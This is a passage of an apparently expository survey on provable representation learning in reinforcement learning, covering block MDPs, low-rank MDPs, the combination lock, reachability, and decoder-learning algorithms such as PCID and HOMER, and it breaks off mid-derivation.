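# Learning state representations with guarantees in reinforcement learning: block MDPs, low-rank MDPs and maximum likelihood

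## Reinforcement learning with large observations and what a guarantee promises

Reinforcement learning studies how an agent can learn to act well by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a reward, and looks for a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. For environments with a few hundred states, theorists can say almost exactly how many attempts this takes. But a robot with a camera hardly ever sees the same image twice, so it needs a small description of its state, called a representation, and has to find one while it is still learning to act. Since about 2019, theorists have studied algorithms that learn a representation and a way of acting at the same time, and have proved how much experience these algorithms need.

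The standard model is the episodic Markov decision process (MDP). An episode lasts H steps, and H is the horizon. At step h the agent observes a state x, chooses one of A actions, receives a reward r_h(x,a) between 0 and 1, and moves to a next state x' with probability P_h(x'|x,a). The word "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. A policy π assigns an action, or a distribution over actions, to every state at every step. Its value V^π is the expected total reward of an episode. Its action-value Q_h^π(x,a) is the expected reward from step h onwards if the agent takes a in x and follows π afterwards, so that

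Q_h^π(x,a) = r_h(x,a) + E[V_{h+1}^π(x') | x,a].

All the proofs also use the occupancy d_h^π(x,a), which is the probability that an agent following π is in state x and takes action a at step h. The value of a policy is the sum of rewards weighted by occupancy, so a mistake about a state affects that value only in proportion to how often the policy visits the state. An agent can therefore ignore states that no policy reaches, but it needs good data about every state that a good policy might visit.

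### The guarantee and its price in states

The usual guarantee is called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) defines it for an algorithm that plays some number of episodes, stops, and returns a policy. The algorithm is (ε,δ)-PAC if, with probability at least 1-δ, that policy's value is within ε of the best possible. The sample complexity is the number of episodes before it stops. Many papers instead bound the regret, the total shortfall against the optimal policy over K episodes. Dividing the regret by K gives the average shortfall, so a regret bound usually yields a sample complexity bound too.

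A tabular algorithm treats every state as a separate entry in a table. Write |X| for the number of distinct states the agent can observe. Darwiche Domingues and colleagues prove that in the worst case any algorithm needs on the order of

|X| A H³ log(1/δ) / ε²

episodes. Their hard example works like a very large slot-machine hall. The agent waits in a starting state, picks a moment to leave, walks down a tree to one of many leaves, and picks an action there. A single combination of moment, leaf and action slightly raises the chance of reaching the rewarding state. Experience at one leaf carries no information about another, so the agent has to try about H|X|A combinations, each of them often enough to detect a small difference. Better algorithms will not remove the factor |X|. The tabular problem is close to settled: Zamir, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Log Gap*, reach a regret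 of order √(H³|X|AK) for large K, which matches the lower bound without even a logarithmic factor to spare.

This is hopeless for images, since even a 10-by-10 grid of black and white pixels has about 10^30 possible values. But images, unlike the leaves of that tree, have common causes. An agent should take the same action when it sees either of two noisy photographs of the same corridor. In a block MDP, for instance, each observation x comes from exactly one of S latent states z, and a function called a decoder recovers z from x. If the agent knew the decoder, it could run a tabular algorithm on S states instead of |X|.

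The learner does not know the decoder, so the theory gives it a class Φ of candidates and assumes that the true one is among them, which is called realizability. The number of samples needed to search the class grows with the logarithm of its size, as supervised learning shows. If random observations came labelled with their latent states, a candidate that errs on at least a tenth of observations would agree with n labels with probability at most 0.9^n, which is below e^(-n/10). The chance that any such candidate agrees with all n labels is then at most |Φ|e^(-n/10), which drops below δ once n exceeds 10·log(|Φ|/δ). A network with a million 32-bit parameters defines a class of up to 2^(32 million) candidates, yet log|Φ| is only about 22 million. That still requires a lot of data, but the amount does not depend on the number of possible images. The goal is therefore a sample bound that is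 polynomial in S (or a similar measure of hidden structure), A, H and 1/ε, and logarithmic in |Φ|.

The restriction to a class of candidate functions is necessary. *FLAMBE* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2020) shows that without it, simple hidden dynamics do not allow a guarantee independent of the number of states.

### The combination lock

In reinforcement learning, nobody supplies the labels, and the agent's own behaviour determines which observations it collects. *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (Misra, Henaff and colleagues, 2019) shows how much trouble this causes with a benchmark called the diabolical combination lock.

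The lock has H steps and 10 actions. Each step has three latent states, two good and one bad, except the first, which has only the two good ones. In each good state exactly one action is correct, and it moves the agent to one of the next step's two good states with equal probability. Any other action moves the agent to the bad state, where it stays until the episode ends. A correct action at the last step gives a reward of 1. As a decoy, moving from a good state to the bad one gives a reward of 0.1 half of the time, so an agent that follows early rewards learns to choose incorrect actions. The agent sees only a vector, of dimension 128 when H = 100, which encodes the latent state and the step, with added Gaussian noise and a fixed rotation that mixes all the coordinates.

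Random play opens the lock with probability 10^-H, or 10^-100 for H = 100. Memorising a sequence of actions does not work either, so the agent has to base its actions on its observations. The correct actions in the two good states are independent random draws, so they differ at about 90 of the 100 steps. At each of those steps a fixed action is right at most half of the time, so any fixed sequence succeeds with probability around 2^-90 at best.

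The lock would be easy if the agent could see the latent states. Once it knew the correct actions up to step h-1, it would reach a good state at step h in every episode, and about twenty more episodes would be enough to try the actions in both good states. A lock with a hundred steps would therefore take about two thousand episodes.

With hidden states the problem becomes circular. To learn a decoder for step 50, the agent needs observations from the good states at step 50. A million episodes of random play contain, on average, one that is still in a good state at step 7. Beyond that point the data contain only observations of the bad state, so no network, however large, can learn to tell the two good states apart. But the agent needs the decoder to get past step 7 reliably, because the two good states require different actions. Misra and colleagues describe decoder learning and exploration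 as interlocking problems, and Agarwal and colleagues make the same point about features in general. The agent can solve both by alternating between them. A rough decoder for the early steps lets it stay in the good states a little longer, the new observations improve the decoder, and the process repeats for later steps. The hard part is proving that errors do not accumulate along the way.

### When the features are known

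It helps to see first how exploration works when somebody hands the agent the right features. In a linear MDP the agent knows a feature map φ(x,a) with d coordinates, and the transitions and rewards satisfy

P_h(x'|x,a) = ⟨φ(x,a), μ_h(x')⟩ and r_h(x,a) = ⟨φ(x,a), θ_h⟩

for some unknown μ_h and θ_h. (A low-rank MDP has the same transition structure, but φ is unknown too.) Take any function V of the next state. Its expected value after taking a in x is

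Σ_{x'} ⟨φ(x,a), μ_h(x')⟩ V(x') = ⟨φ(x,a), w⟩, with w = Σ_{x'} μ_h(x')V(x').

The backed-up value of any V is therefore linear in φ, so the agent needs to estimate only d numbers. Hence every policy's action-value is also linear in φ.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, turn this into an algorithm, LSVI-UCB (least-squares value iteration with upper confidence bounds). Before each episode it works backwards from step H to step 1. At each step it takes all past transitions (x,a,x') and fits, by regularised least squares on φ(x,a), the reward plus the estimated value of x'. It then adds the bonus

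α · √(φ(x,a)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ(x,a)), where Σ = λI + the sum of φφᵀ over past visits at that step,

and caps the result at H. In the episode itself the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Jin and colleagues read 1/(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ) as the effective number of samples in the direction φ, so the bonus behaves like α/√n. If φ has a single 1 for each state-action pair and zeros elsewhere, the bonus is exactly a visit count of this kind.

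If α is of order dH, up to logarithmic factors, the estimates are above the true optimal values with high probability. A fixed regression target would need only √d·H. Here the target depends on the same data as the fit, so the bound has to hold for every value function the algorithm could produce, which adds a factor of √d. With optimistic estimates, the agent can do badly in an episode only if it visits state-action pairs with large bonuses or has bad luck, which averages out over episodes. Total regret is then at most about twice the sum of the bonuses along the agent's paths.

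The elliptical potential argument explains why that sum is small even though the agent may never see a state twice. Suppose Σ starts as the two-dimensional identity matrix and the agent visits the direction (1,0) 99 times. Σ then has diagonal entries 100 and 1, so the squared width φᵀΣ⁻¹φ is 0.01 for (1,0) and still 1 for (0,1). For (1,1)/√2 it is about 0.5, because half of that vector's squared length lies along the well-covered direction (1,0). One visit to (1,1)/√2 then lowers the squared width of (0,1) from 1 to about 0.67, although the agent has never visited (0,1). Every visit to a poorly covered direction reduces the remaining uncertainty, which is limited in two dimensions, so the sum stays small.

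The determinant of Σ makes this exact. A visit to φ multiplies it by 1 + φᵀΣ⁻¹φ. But the feature vectors have length at most 1, so after K visits the determinant cannot exceed (1+K)^d. Taking logarithms gives

sum of φᵀΣ⁻¹φ over K visits ≤ 2d·log(1+K).

For d = 2 and K = 1000, the right-hand side is about 28, so at most 110 of the thousand visits can have a squared width above 1/4. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the widths add up to about √(dK) per step. Multiplying this by H steps and by α gives a regret of order √(d³H⁴K), and so a sample complexity of order d³H⁴/ε² episodes. A remark in the paper gives H³ instead of H⁴, but the paper's regret bound implies H⁴, which Steier (2025) also reports in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*. Neither the regret bound nor the sample complexity depends on the number of states or actions. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for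 Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2022) later reduced the regret to order d√(H³K), which is optimal up to logarithms.

The argument relies on measuring coverage in one fixed coordinate system. When a learner revises φ after every episode, the coordinates keep changing, and the determinant is no longer guaranteed to grow predictably. Any method that learns its features has to address this problem.

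### Why the features have to describe the transitions

A linear model of the transitions is a strong assumption. The weaker assumption that the features make only the optimal policy linear, or only its action-values, is not enough, even though these are all the agent needs in the end.

Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, use a binary tree with H levels and a reward at one leaf. A single feature, +1 for left and -1 for right, makes the optimal policy linear, because at each level one sign points towards the reward. But the agent cannot tell from the feature which sign is correct, so it must search about 2^H leaves. They strengthen the example so that the best action is better than the alternatives by a clear margin in every state, and still obtain a lower bound of order min(2^H, 2^d) trajectories, where d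 is the feature dimension. The bound holds even if the agent knows the transitions and only the reward is unknown.

Optimal action-values carry more information than an optimal policy, and whether it suffices for them to be linear stayed open a little longer. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020) showed in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* that it does not. An agent may need min(e^Ω(d), Ω(2^H)) queries even with a simulator that lets it try any action in any state. Their construction has a huge set of actions with nearly orthogonal features. One action is better than the others, but its advantage is exponentially small near the end of the episode.

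Linear transitions avoid both problems because they make the backup of every function linear in φ, including the inaccurate estimates an algorithm makes before it finds the optimum. Jin and colleagues also prove a partial converse for the case where there are finitely many states and each has two actions with different features. If every policy's backup maps linear functions to linear functions, then the transitions must be linear in φ.

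A learned model of the transitions also has to be close to the true one as a whole distribution, not just at each next state. Du and colleagues show that learning can remain exponentially hard when the linear model gets each transition probability right to within an error of order √(H/d). If the model is instead within ζ in total variation, which adds up the errors over all next states, LSVI-UCB incurs only extra regret of order ζdH per step.

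### Model-free, model-based, oracles and missing rewards

In tabular work, "model-free" usually describes methods such as Q-learning, which store action-values but no table of transition probabilities. The literature on learned representations distinguishes model-free from model-based methods by what the learner must be able to represent. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Block MDPs*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2022) call a method model-free if it searches only for φ, or for a decoder. A model-based method also searches a second class, Υ, for the function μ(x'), so it has to describe the distribution of the next observation, which is hard for camera images. The label does not extend to the proofs, since Zhang and colleagues analyse their own model-free algorithm as if it planned in an implicit model.

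An oracle is a subroutine that the analysis treats as quick, such as fitting a regression over Φ or finding the model in Φ and Υ with the highest likelihood. An algorithm is oracle-efficient if it runs in polynomial time when each oracle call counts as a single operation (Uehara, Zhang and Sun, 2021, *Representation Learning for Online and Offline RL in Low-rank MDPs*). Oracles do not reduce the amount of data needed, because one could always replace them by trying every candidate in turn. Using an oracle assumes that the optimisation succeeds, which for neural networks is a hope based on practical experience.

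Some algorithms explore without a reward. In the protocol of *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the agent first explores and records only states and actions. It is then given a reward function, possibly chosen adversarially, and must compute a near-optimal policy from the data it already has. In linear MDPs, the exploration bonus can replace the missing reward. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) has the agent maximise a scaled bonus during exploration, which directs it to where it has little data. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) argues that in linear MDPs this takes no more data than learning one task, apart from powers of the horizon, because directions in feature space that are hard to reach need less data when no policy can spend much time there. The reward-free goal suits learned features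 because a φ that describes the transitions can be used with any reward. Agarwal and colleagues accordingly ask for a model whose predictions are accurate, in total variation, on the states that any policy visits. The practical drawback is that even when an informative reward is available, the agent cannot use it to decide which parts of the environment to skip.

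## Block and low-rank transition structure

The combination lock and the linear MDP both allow enormous observation spaces but have simple transitions, which depend on a few hidden states in the lock and on d features in the linear MDP. Most of the theory assumes one of two models based on these ideas, the block MDP and the low-rank MDP.

### Definitions

*Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding* (Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "block MDP". In a block MDP, the environment has S latent states, which the agent never sees. In latent state z, the environment produces an observation x with probability o(x|z), and after action a it moves to latent state z' with probability T(z'|z,a). Both probabilities may change from step to step.

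Many partially observed problems fit this description so far. A block MDP also requires that two different latent states never produce the same observation. The observations then fall into S disjoint blocks, and a decoder ψ maps each x to the latent state it came from. The transition probability between observations is

P(x'|x,a) = T(ψ(x')|ψ(x),a) · o(x'|ψ(x')).

The current observation therefore contains everything that bears on the future, and the agent gains nothing by remembering earlier ones.

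A low-rank MDP has the transitions of a linear MDP, P(x'|x,a) = ⟨φ(x,a), μ(x')⟩, but both d-dimensional functions are unknown. If one writes the transition probabilities as a matrix, with a row for each pair (x,a) and a column for each x', its rank is at most d. Agarwal and colleagues add the usual normalisation:

‖φ(x,a)‖ ≤ 1, and ‖Σ_{x'} μ(x')g(x')‖ ≤ √d for every function g with values between 0 and 1.

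The normalisation ensures that a value function between 0 and 1 has a weight vector of length at most √d. Without it, one could multiply φ by 0.001 and μ by 1,000 and leave every transition probability unchanged, but the regularisation term in a least-squares fit would then outweigh the data. For continuous states, *Efficient Model-Free Exploration in Low-Rank MDPs* (Mhammedi, Block and colleagues, 2023) replaces the sum with an integral, so that ⟨φ,μ⟩ is a probability density.

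Even the normalised features are not unique. Rotating φ and μ by the same rotation matrix does not change the transition probabilities, so a learner cannot identify φ from any amount of data. It can at best recover the transition probabilities, or features that serve equally well.

### One small block MDP, factored twice

Suppose a robot moves between two rooms. In each room its camera produces one of 1,000 images with equal probability, and no image occurs in both rooms. The robot can choose "stay" or "go", but either action can fail. The latent state is the room, and there are two natural choices for φ.

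| Room in image x | Action | One-hot φ(x,a) | Next-room φ(x,a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stay | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.9, 0.1) |
| 1 | go | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0.2, 0.8) |
| 2 | stay | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0.1, 0.9) |
| 2 | go | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0.7, 0.3) |

In the one-hot version, φ encodes the robot's room and action, and μ contains the dynamics. For an image x' from room 2, μ(x') lists the probability of that image after each of the four room-action pairs, 0.001 · (0.1, 0.8, 0.9, 0.3). If the robot is in room 1 and chooses "go", the inner product is 0.0008. In the other version, φ contains the probabilities of the next room, (0.2, 0.8) for this pair, and μ(x') contains only the emission probabilities, (0, 0.001). The inner product is again 0.0008. Both versions satisfy the normalisation, but in general the one-hot features have dimension S·A and the next-state probabilities have dimension S.

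A decoder alone determines the one-hot features, so a class of candidate decoders gives a class of candidate features. Any reward that is a function of the latent state and action is also linear in these features. The S-dimensional features have fewer dimensions, but they contain unknown transition probabilities, which the class Φ must also cover.

Papers use both conventions, and the choice changes their bounds. Zhang and colleagues describe a block MDP as having rank SA, but in their comparison of algorithms they take d = S when they convert the bound of Uehara and colleagues, which grows as d⁴A², to S⁴A². With d = SA, the bound would become S⁴A⁶, which is 10,000 times larger for ten actions. The comparison also multiplies the published bound of OLIVE, a statistically efficient but computationally intractable algorithm, by SA to account for the search over weights on one-hot features.

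### Latent variables and non-negative rank

Agarwal and colleagues relate the two models by treating each transition as two random draws. The pair (x,a) determines a distribution p(z|x,a) over a latent variable z, and the value drawn for z then emits the next state from o(x'|z):

P(x'|x,a) = Σ_z p(z|x,a) · o(x'|z).

This is a low-rank factorisation with p as φ and o as μ, and its dimension is the number of values z can take. Agarwal and colleagues call p and o simplex features because they are probability distributions. Every MDP has such a representation, since z could be the next state, so the question is how few values of z are enough.

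In the two-room example, z is the next room. More generally, several values of z may emit the same x'. The environment is still fully observed, because the next draw of z depends only on x' and the next action, not on the z that produced x'. A block MDP is the special case in which no two values of z can emit the same x'. General low-rank MDPs are less restrictive than those with simplex features, because φ and μ may have negative entries as long as every inner product is a valid probability.

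Ruling out overlap can greatly increase the number of latent variables needed. Agarwal and colleagues consider a single starting state with two actions. Action 1 leads to each of N next states with equal probability, and action 2 leads to state i with probability proportional to i. Two latent variables, one per action, describe these transitions exactly, so the rank is 2. For N = 4, the probabilities are 0.25 each under action 1, and 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 under action 2.

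In a block MDP, the action can influence only which block comes next, and the relative frequencies of observations within a block are fixed. States 1 and 2 are equally likely under action 1, but state 2 is twice as likely as state 1 under action 2, so they cannot share a block. The same comparison rules out every other pair, so a block MDP needs N latent states, even if nothing afterwards depends on which state the agent reached.

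The benefit of allowing negative entries is less obvious. Suppose an agent chooses one of the four sides of a square and lands on one of that side's two corners, each with probability 1/2. If the corners have coordinates (u,v), where u and v are each 1 or -1, then the right side leads to corner (u,v) with probability (1+u)/4, the left side with probability (1-u)/4, the top with (1+v)/4 and the bottom with (1-v)/4. Each probability is the inner product of (u,v,1)/4 with a vector of three numbers determined by the side, such as (-1,0,1) for the left side, so the transition matrix has rank 3.

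But three latent variables are not enough, because four of the transitions each need their own: from the right side to the top right corner, from the top to the top left, from the left to the bottom left, and from the bottom to the bottom right. If a single latent variable accounted for both of the first two, an agent that chose the right side would sometimes land on the top left corner, which never happens. Any other pair of the four leads to a similar contradiction.

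The non-negative rank of a matrix is the smallest number of terms in a factorisation without negative entries. For a matrix of transition probabilities, it equals the smallest number of latent variables. The non-negative rank exceeds the ordinary rank by one for the square, but Agarwal and colleagues use a more complicated shape where the gap is exponential.

The construction uses all the ways of joining n points into pairs, with n even, called perfect matchings. Each matching corresponds to a list of n(n-1)/2 zeros and ones, with one entry for every possible pair. These lists are the corners of a polytope. An odd number of points cannot all be paired among themselves, so at least one pair must link them to the rest, and this requirement determines the polytope's sides.

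In the MDP, each state-action pair stands for an odd-sized set of between 3 and n-3 points, and each next state is a matching. The probability of a matching is proportional to one less than the number of its pairs that link the set to the rest. This number is linear in the list of zeros and ones that marks which pairs are in the matching, so the rank is at most n(n-1)/2 + 1. For n = 20 that is 191, although there are about 650 million matchings. The non-negative rank, however, is at least 2^Ω(n), by a theorem of Thomas Rothvoß.

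A learner restricted to simplex features could therefore need exponentially many of them in an environment of modest rank. But the example comes from combinatorial optimisation and shows little about how often this gap occurs in robotics or games. Agarwal and colleagues themselves expect the number of latent variables to be close to the rank in many problems.

### Why the learner also needs a function class

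Low rank limits how complicated the transitions are, but it does not let the agent interpret an unfamiliar observation. Agarwal and colleagues prove this by embedding a classification problem in a two-step MDP. The agent first sees one of M images at random. For each image, one of two actions is correct and leads to a state with reward 1, while the other leads to a state with reward 0. Let φ(x,a) be (1,0) if action a is correct for image x and (0,1) otherwise, and let μ be (1,0) for the state with reward 1 and (0,1) for the state with reward 0. This gives a rank-2 factorisation of the transitions. The environment is also a block MDP whose latent state at the first step is the correct action.

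If the correct action for each image is chosen by a fair coin flip, a learner finds out the correct action for only one image per episode. After M/2 episodes, at least half of the images are still new, and any policy is wrong on those half of the time on average, so the expected loss is at least 1/4. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that for any algorithm with at most M/2 episodes, there is an environment of this kind in which its policy is suboptimal by at least 1/8, with probability at least 1/8. The number of samples must grow in proportion to M, even though μ is trivial here and only φ is unknown.

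*Realizability* solves this problem, because a class Φ that contains the true φ lets the agent generalize from images it has seen to images it has not. Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm, which fits φ and μ by maximum likelihood, also needs the true μ to lie in Υ. *Nearly Optimal Latent State Decoding in Block MDPs* (2022) uses no such class and estimates the decoder from data collected by a fixed policy, but the lower bound applies to any such method that aims for a near-optimal policy.

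A class of policies is a much weaker substitute. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning with Low-Rank MDPs and Rich Observations* (Dann, Mansour and colleagues, 2021) studies an agent that is given a finite class Π of policies and must do about as well as the best of them. Low rank helps here because, if the transition probabilities are the same at every step and a policy's transition matrix has rank d, the policy's expected reward at any later step is a fixed linear combination of its expected rewards at the d steps before. The agent can therefore act at random, estimate each policy's rewards over the first 3d steps from the episodes in which the random actions agreed with that policy, and extrapolate to the end.

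But such agreement is rare. With ten actions and rank 5, random play agrees with a given policy for 15 steps only once in 10^15 episodes. The full bound is of order

(H/d)^(4d) · A^(3d) · log(d|Π|/δ) / ε²,

and Dann and colleagues prove that any algorithm needs at least on the order of (H/d)^(d/2)/ε² samples, even with two actions. The exponential dependence on the rank is unavoidable.

*The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari, 2025) finds that policy classes remain insufficient in block MDPs even if they contain the optimal policy and the agent can return to any state it has already seen. It gives a positive result when the agent can also restart episodes from a distribution that covers the state space well. This might be possible in a simulator but usually not with a physical robot.

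### Reachability

Many algorithms also require *reachability*, which means that for every latent state z at every step, some policy reaches z with probability at least η. In a low-rank MDP, the same condition applies to the values of the latent variable.

Reachability guarantees that a suitable policy exists, but the agent still has to find it, so exploration can still be hard. In the combination lock, the right policy reaches each good state with probability 1/2, and the bad state is easy to reach, so η is 1/2 for any horizon. But random play almost never gets far into the lock.

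The assumption is needed mainly for the proofs. If no policy reaches a latent state with probability above one in a million, the agent needs about a million episodes to see it once. Acting badly from that state onwards lowers the value by at most H/1,000,000, so the agent can ignore it, but sample bounds that grow with 1/η still become useless in such an environment. Zhang and colleagues also object that nobody can verify the assumption in advance. Mhammedi and colleagues discuss a weaker version, in which the best policy's probability of reaching x must be at least η‖μ(x)‖, but guarantees based on it also fail when η is zero.

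Reachability also restricts which low-rank MDPs the theory covers. Agarwal and colleagues prove that when reachability holds, the number of latent variables is at most dA²/η².

The proof considers an agent that follows any policy up to step h-1 and then takes a random action at step h. The probability of then drawing z is an inner product ⟨v, b_z⟩, where v is the policy's average feature vector at step h-1 and b_z does not depend on the policy. Some policy reaches z with probability at least η, and making its last action random reduces this probability by a factor of at most A. Since v has length at most 1, b_z must have length at least η/A.

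The next step is to add the vectors b_z over all z, each with a plus or minus sign. The signs can be chosen one at a time so that the squared length of the total is at least the sum of the individual squared lengths, which is at least η²/A² times the number of latent variables. The normalisation of μ keeps the squared length of any such total at most order d, and the bound follows.

The bound is loose for small problems. With d = 3, A = 10 and η = 1/2, it allows 1,200 latent variables. But it rules out the exponential gap in the matching example, unless η is exponentially small or the number of actions is exponentially large. Reachability therefore excludes many of the environments that make low-rank MDPs much more expressive than simplex features. Uehara and colleagues raise this point about the algorithm in *Model-free Representation Learning and Exploration in Low-rank MDPs* (Modi, Chen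 and colleagues, 2021), which assumes reachability. They argue that the algorithm is really for environments with small non-negative rank, because its sample bound grows with 1/η.

### Where the block assumption fits

Du and colleagues introduced the block MDP to model problems such as grid worlds that the agent sees as images, and sensors that give noisy readings of a simple state. Steier suggests a robot arm whose camera records millions of pixels but whose task depends on about twenty joint angles and positions. This state is low-dimensional but continuous, so a block MDP would have to divide it into cells, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. A low-rank model avoids hard boundaries between cells, but smooth dynamics with Gaussian noise are usually only approximately low-rank.

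The assumption fails when two places look the same. A robot in one of two identical corridors cannot tell from a single image which corridor it is in. Remembering earlier images often solves this, but it requires a more complicated decoder. In an example that Misra and colleagues take from the game Minecraft, the observation consists of all the images so far.

Noise can also break the assumption. Gaussian noise can in principle turn any vector into any other, so even the combination lock is not strictly a block MDP. If the noise is small, latent states are so rarely confused that this hardly matters. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) studies perturbed block MDPs, in which decoding works only approximately. Du and colleagues admit that requiring disjoint blocks seems severe, but point out that efficient learning is impossible without them if the reward can depend arbitrarily on the latent state.

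Irrelevant events that persist cause a different problem. Suppose the robot's camera also sees twenty lamps that people occasionally switch on or off. The lamps have no effect on the task, but their current setting helps to predict the next image. A block MDP has to treat each combination of lamp settings as a separate latent state, which multiplies S by about a million. A low-rank MDP does not avoid this growth, because the ranks of independent processes multiply too. Flicker that is independent from one image to the next, by contrast, adds no latent states.

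An *exogenous* block MDP separates the part of the latent state that actions affect from the part that evolves on its own. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) uses this model to study imitation learning, and *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026) uses it to describe video data.

To check for latent structure in practice, Steier proposes embedding recorded transitions with a kernel or a neural network and looking at the singular values of the resulting matrix. If a few of them account for most of the variation, the transitions probably have low rank. However, the check covers only the transitions in the data. In a long combination lock, random play is almost always in the bad state at later steps, so the spectrum would make the environment look even simpler than it is.

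## Recovering the latent states of a block MDP by prediction

The agent has no labels for the latent states, but it has a record of which action it took before each observation and which policy it was following. Several algorithms use this record in place of labels. They train a decoder to predict something about the past, chosen so that the best prediction depends on the observation only through the latent state.

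An encoder trained to compress and reconstruct observations can discard the latent state, as Misra and colleagues show. In one version of their example, an observation has 128 bits. The first bit gives the latent state, and the other 127 are coin flips. There are two latent states, and one of them occurs 90% of the time. If the encoder can store only one bit, the rest have to be guessed in the reconstruction. Storing the state bit leads to 63.5 wrong bits on average. Storing a coin flip and always guessing the more common state leads to 63.1, so the best reconstruction discards the latent state.

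Another classical criterion, bisimulation, merges observations that have the same rewards and the same probabilities of moving to each merged group. Until the agent has found a reward, merging all observations into one group satisfies this criterion.

Predicting the past avoids both problems. Let w be anything that happened before the environment produced x', such as the previous action, and let z' be the latent state of x'. By Bayes' rule,

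P(w|x') = P(w,z')·o(x'|z') / (P(z')·o(x'|z')) = P(w|z').

The emission probability o(x'|z') cancels because x' depends on the past only through z'. The correct prediction is therefore the same for all images of the same room, however different they look, so a good predictor does not need to split a latent state. Whether it also separates different latent states depends on the choice of w.

### Predicting the previous state and action

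The paper by Du and colleagues that introduced block MDPs also proposed an algorithm called PCID (policy cover via inductive decoding). It predicts the previous latent state together with the previous action. PCID works forward one step at a time. When it turns to step h, it already has a decoder for step h-1 and a policy cover, which is a small set of policies that together reach every latent state at that step about as often as any policy can. It then does the following:

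1. The agent picks a policy from the cover at random, follows it to step h-1, and takes a random action a. It decodes the observation there as ẑ, sees the next observation x', and records (ẑ,a,x'). It repeats this many times.
2. It fits a function g(x') by least squares. The target is a vector of length SA with a 1 in the position for (ẑ,a) and zeros elsewhere.
3. It collects new observations and clusters their vectors g(x'). It takes any vector as a centre, puts all vectors within a small distance into the same cluster, removes them, and starts again with what is left. Each cluster becomes a latent state, and the new decoder assigns an observation to the nearest centre.
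4. It estimates the transition probabilities between decoded states. For each new state it then computes, by dynamic programming, the policy most likely to reach that state. These policies form the cover for step h.

Least squares estimates a conditional mean, so g(x') approaches the probabilities of the possible previous pairs given z':

b(z,a|z') = T(z'|z,a)ν(z,a) / Σ T(z'|z̃,ã)ν(z̃,ã),

where ν(z,a) is the frequency of the pair in the data and the sum runs over all pairs. Du and colleagues call this the backward probability vector of z'. In the two-room example, if the four room-action pairs are equally frequent, every image of room 1 has the vector (0.47, 0.11, 0.05, 0.37) and every image of room 2 has (0.05, 0.38, 0.43, 0.14). The absolute differences between the two add up to about 1.3, out of a possible 2, so the clusters are easy to separate.

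PCID assumes that this distance is at least some margin γ for any two latent states at the same step. It also assumes reachability, realizability and a fixed starting state. Under these assumptions it finds, for every latent state, a policy whose probability of reaching that state is within ε of the best possible. The regression needs on the order of

S⁴A⁴H·log|G| / (εη³γ²)

episodes at each step, where G is the class that contains g and S counts only the latent states of a single step. Estimating the transitions takes about S²AH²/(ηε²) more.

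The theorem also requires ε to be no larger than order η³γ/(S⁴A³H), because a decoding mistake at one step becomes a wrong label at the next. Even at the largest permitted ε, the regression needs on the order of S⁸A⁷H²·log|G|/(η⁶γ³) episodes per step. Halving the margin γ multiplies this number by eight, and halving the reachability η multiplies it by 64.

The guarantee is much better if each action taken in a latent state always leads to the same next state. Then η is 1, and γ is 2 because the backward vectors of two different states do not overlap. A fixed sequence of actions always ends in the same latent state, so the agent can use the sequence as the label instead of relying on an earlier decoder. Du and colleagues prove that about S²A²H·log|G| episodes are enough to find, for each state, a policy that reaches it with certainty.

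But the margin assumption excludes the combination lock. A correct action there leads to either of the next two good states with equal probability, so both have the same backward vector and γ is zero. PCID therefore puts them in one cluster. Because its policies see only the decoded state, the agent must take the same action in both, although the correct actions usually differ. Misra and colleagues found that PCID failed on the lock at every horizon they tried. A random starting state causes a similar problem because there is no earlier step to predict. In their worst case, the probability of reaching some states shrinks exponentially with the horizon.

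### Telling real transitions from shuffled ones

Merging the two good states would do no harm if the policies could still depend on the observations. Any policy that often reaches one of the good states reaches the other equally often, so the agent does not need to aim for them separately and only needs to choose different actions in the two states. For this reason HOMER, the algorithm of Misra and colleagues, uses learned states as targets for exploration, but its policies choose actions from the raw observation.

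HOMER learns the targets for step h by training a classifier to distinguish real transitions from imposters. Twice, the agent follows a random policy from its cover to step h-1 and takes a random action, which gives two independent transitions (x₁,a₁,x₁') and (x₂,a₂,x₂'). It then flips a coin, storing (x₁,a₁,x₁') with the label "real" on heads and (x₁,a₁,x₂') with the label "imposter" on tails.

Its best possible answer is easy to derive. Suppose the pair (x,a) has frequency D(x,a) in the data, and the next observation x' has overall frequency ρ(x'). A real triple (x,a,x') then has probability D(x,a)P(x'|x,a), and an imposter has probability D(x,a)ρ(x'). Since both labels are equally common, the probability that a given triple is real is

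f(x,a,x') = P(x'|x,a) / (P(x'|x,a) + ρ(x')).

In a block MDP, P(x'|x,a) = T(z'|z,a)·o(x'|z') and ρ(x') = ρ(z')·o(x'|z'). The emission probability cancels again, which leaves

f(x,a,x') = T(z'|z,a) / (T(z'|z,a) + ρ(z')).

If all four room-action pairs are equally common in the two-room example, 52.5% of the next images show room 2. An image of room 2 after "go" in room 1 is therefore real with probability 0.8/(0.8+0.525), or about 0.60. The probability is 0.16 after "stay" in room 1.

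HOMER forces the classifier to pass both observations through a bottleneck. One function maps x to one of N codes, another maps x' to one of N codes, and the classifier may use only the two codes and the action. If two observations x₁' and x₂' receive the same code, f must be equal for them after every (x,a). The formula for f then implies that

P(x₁'|x,a) = c · P(x₂'|x,a)

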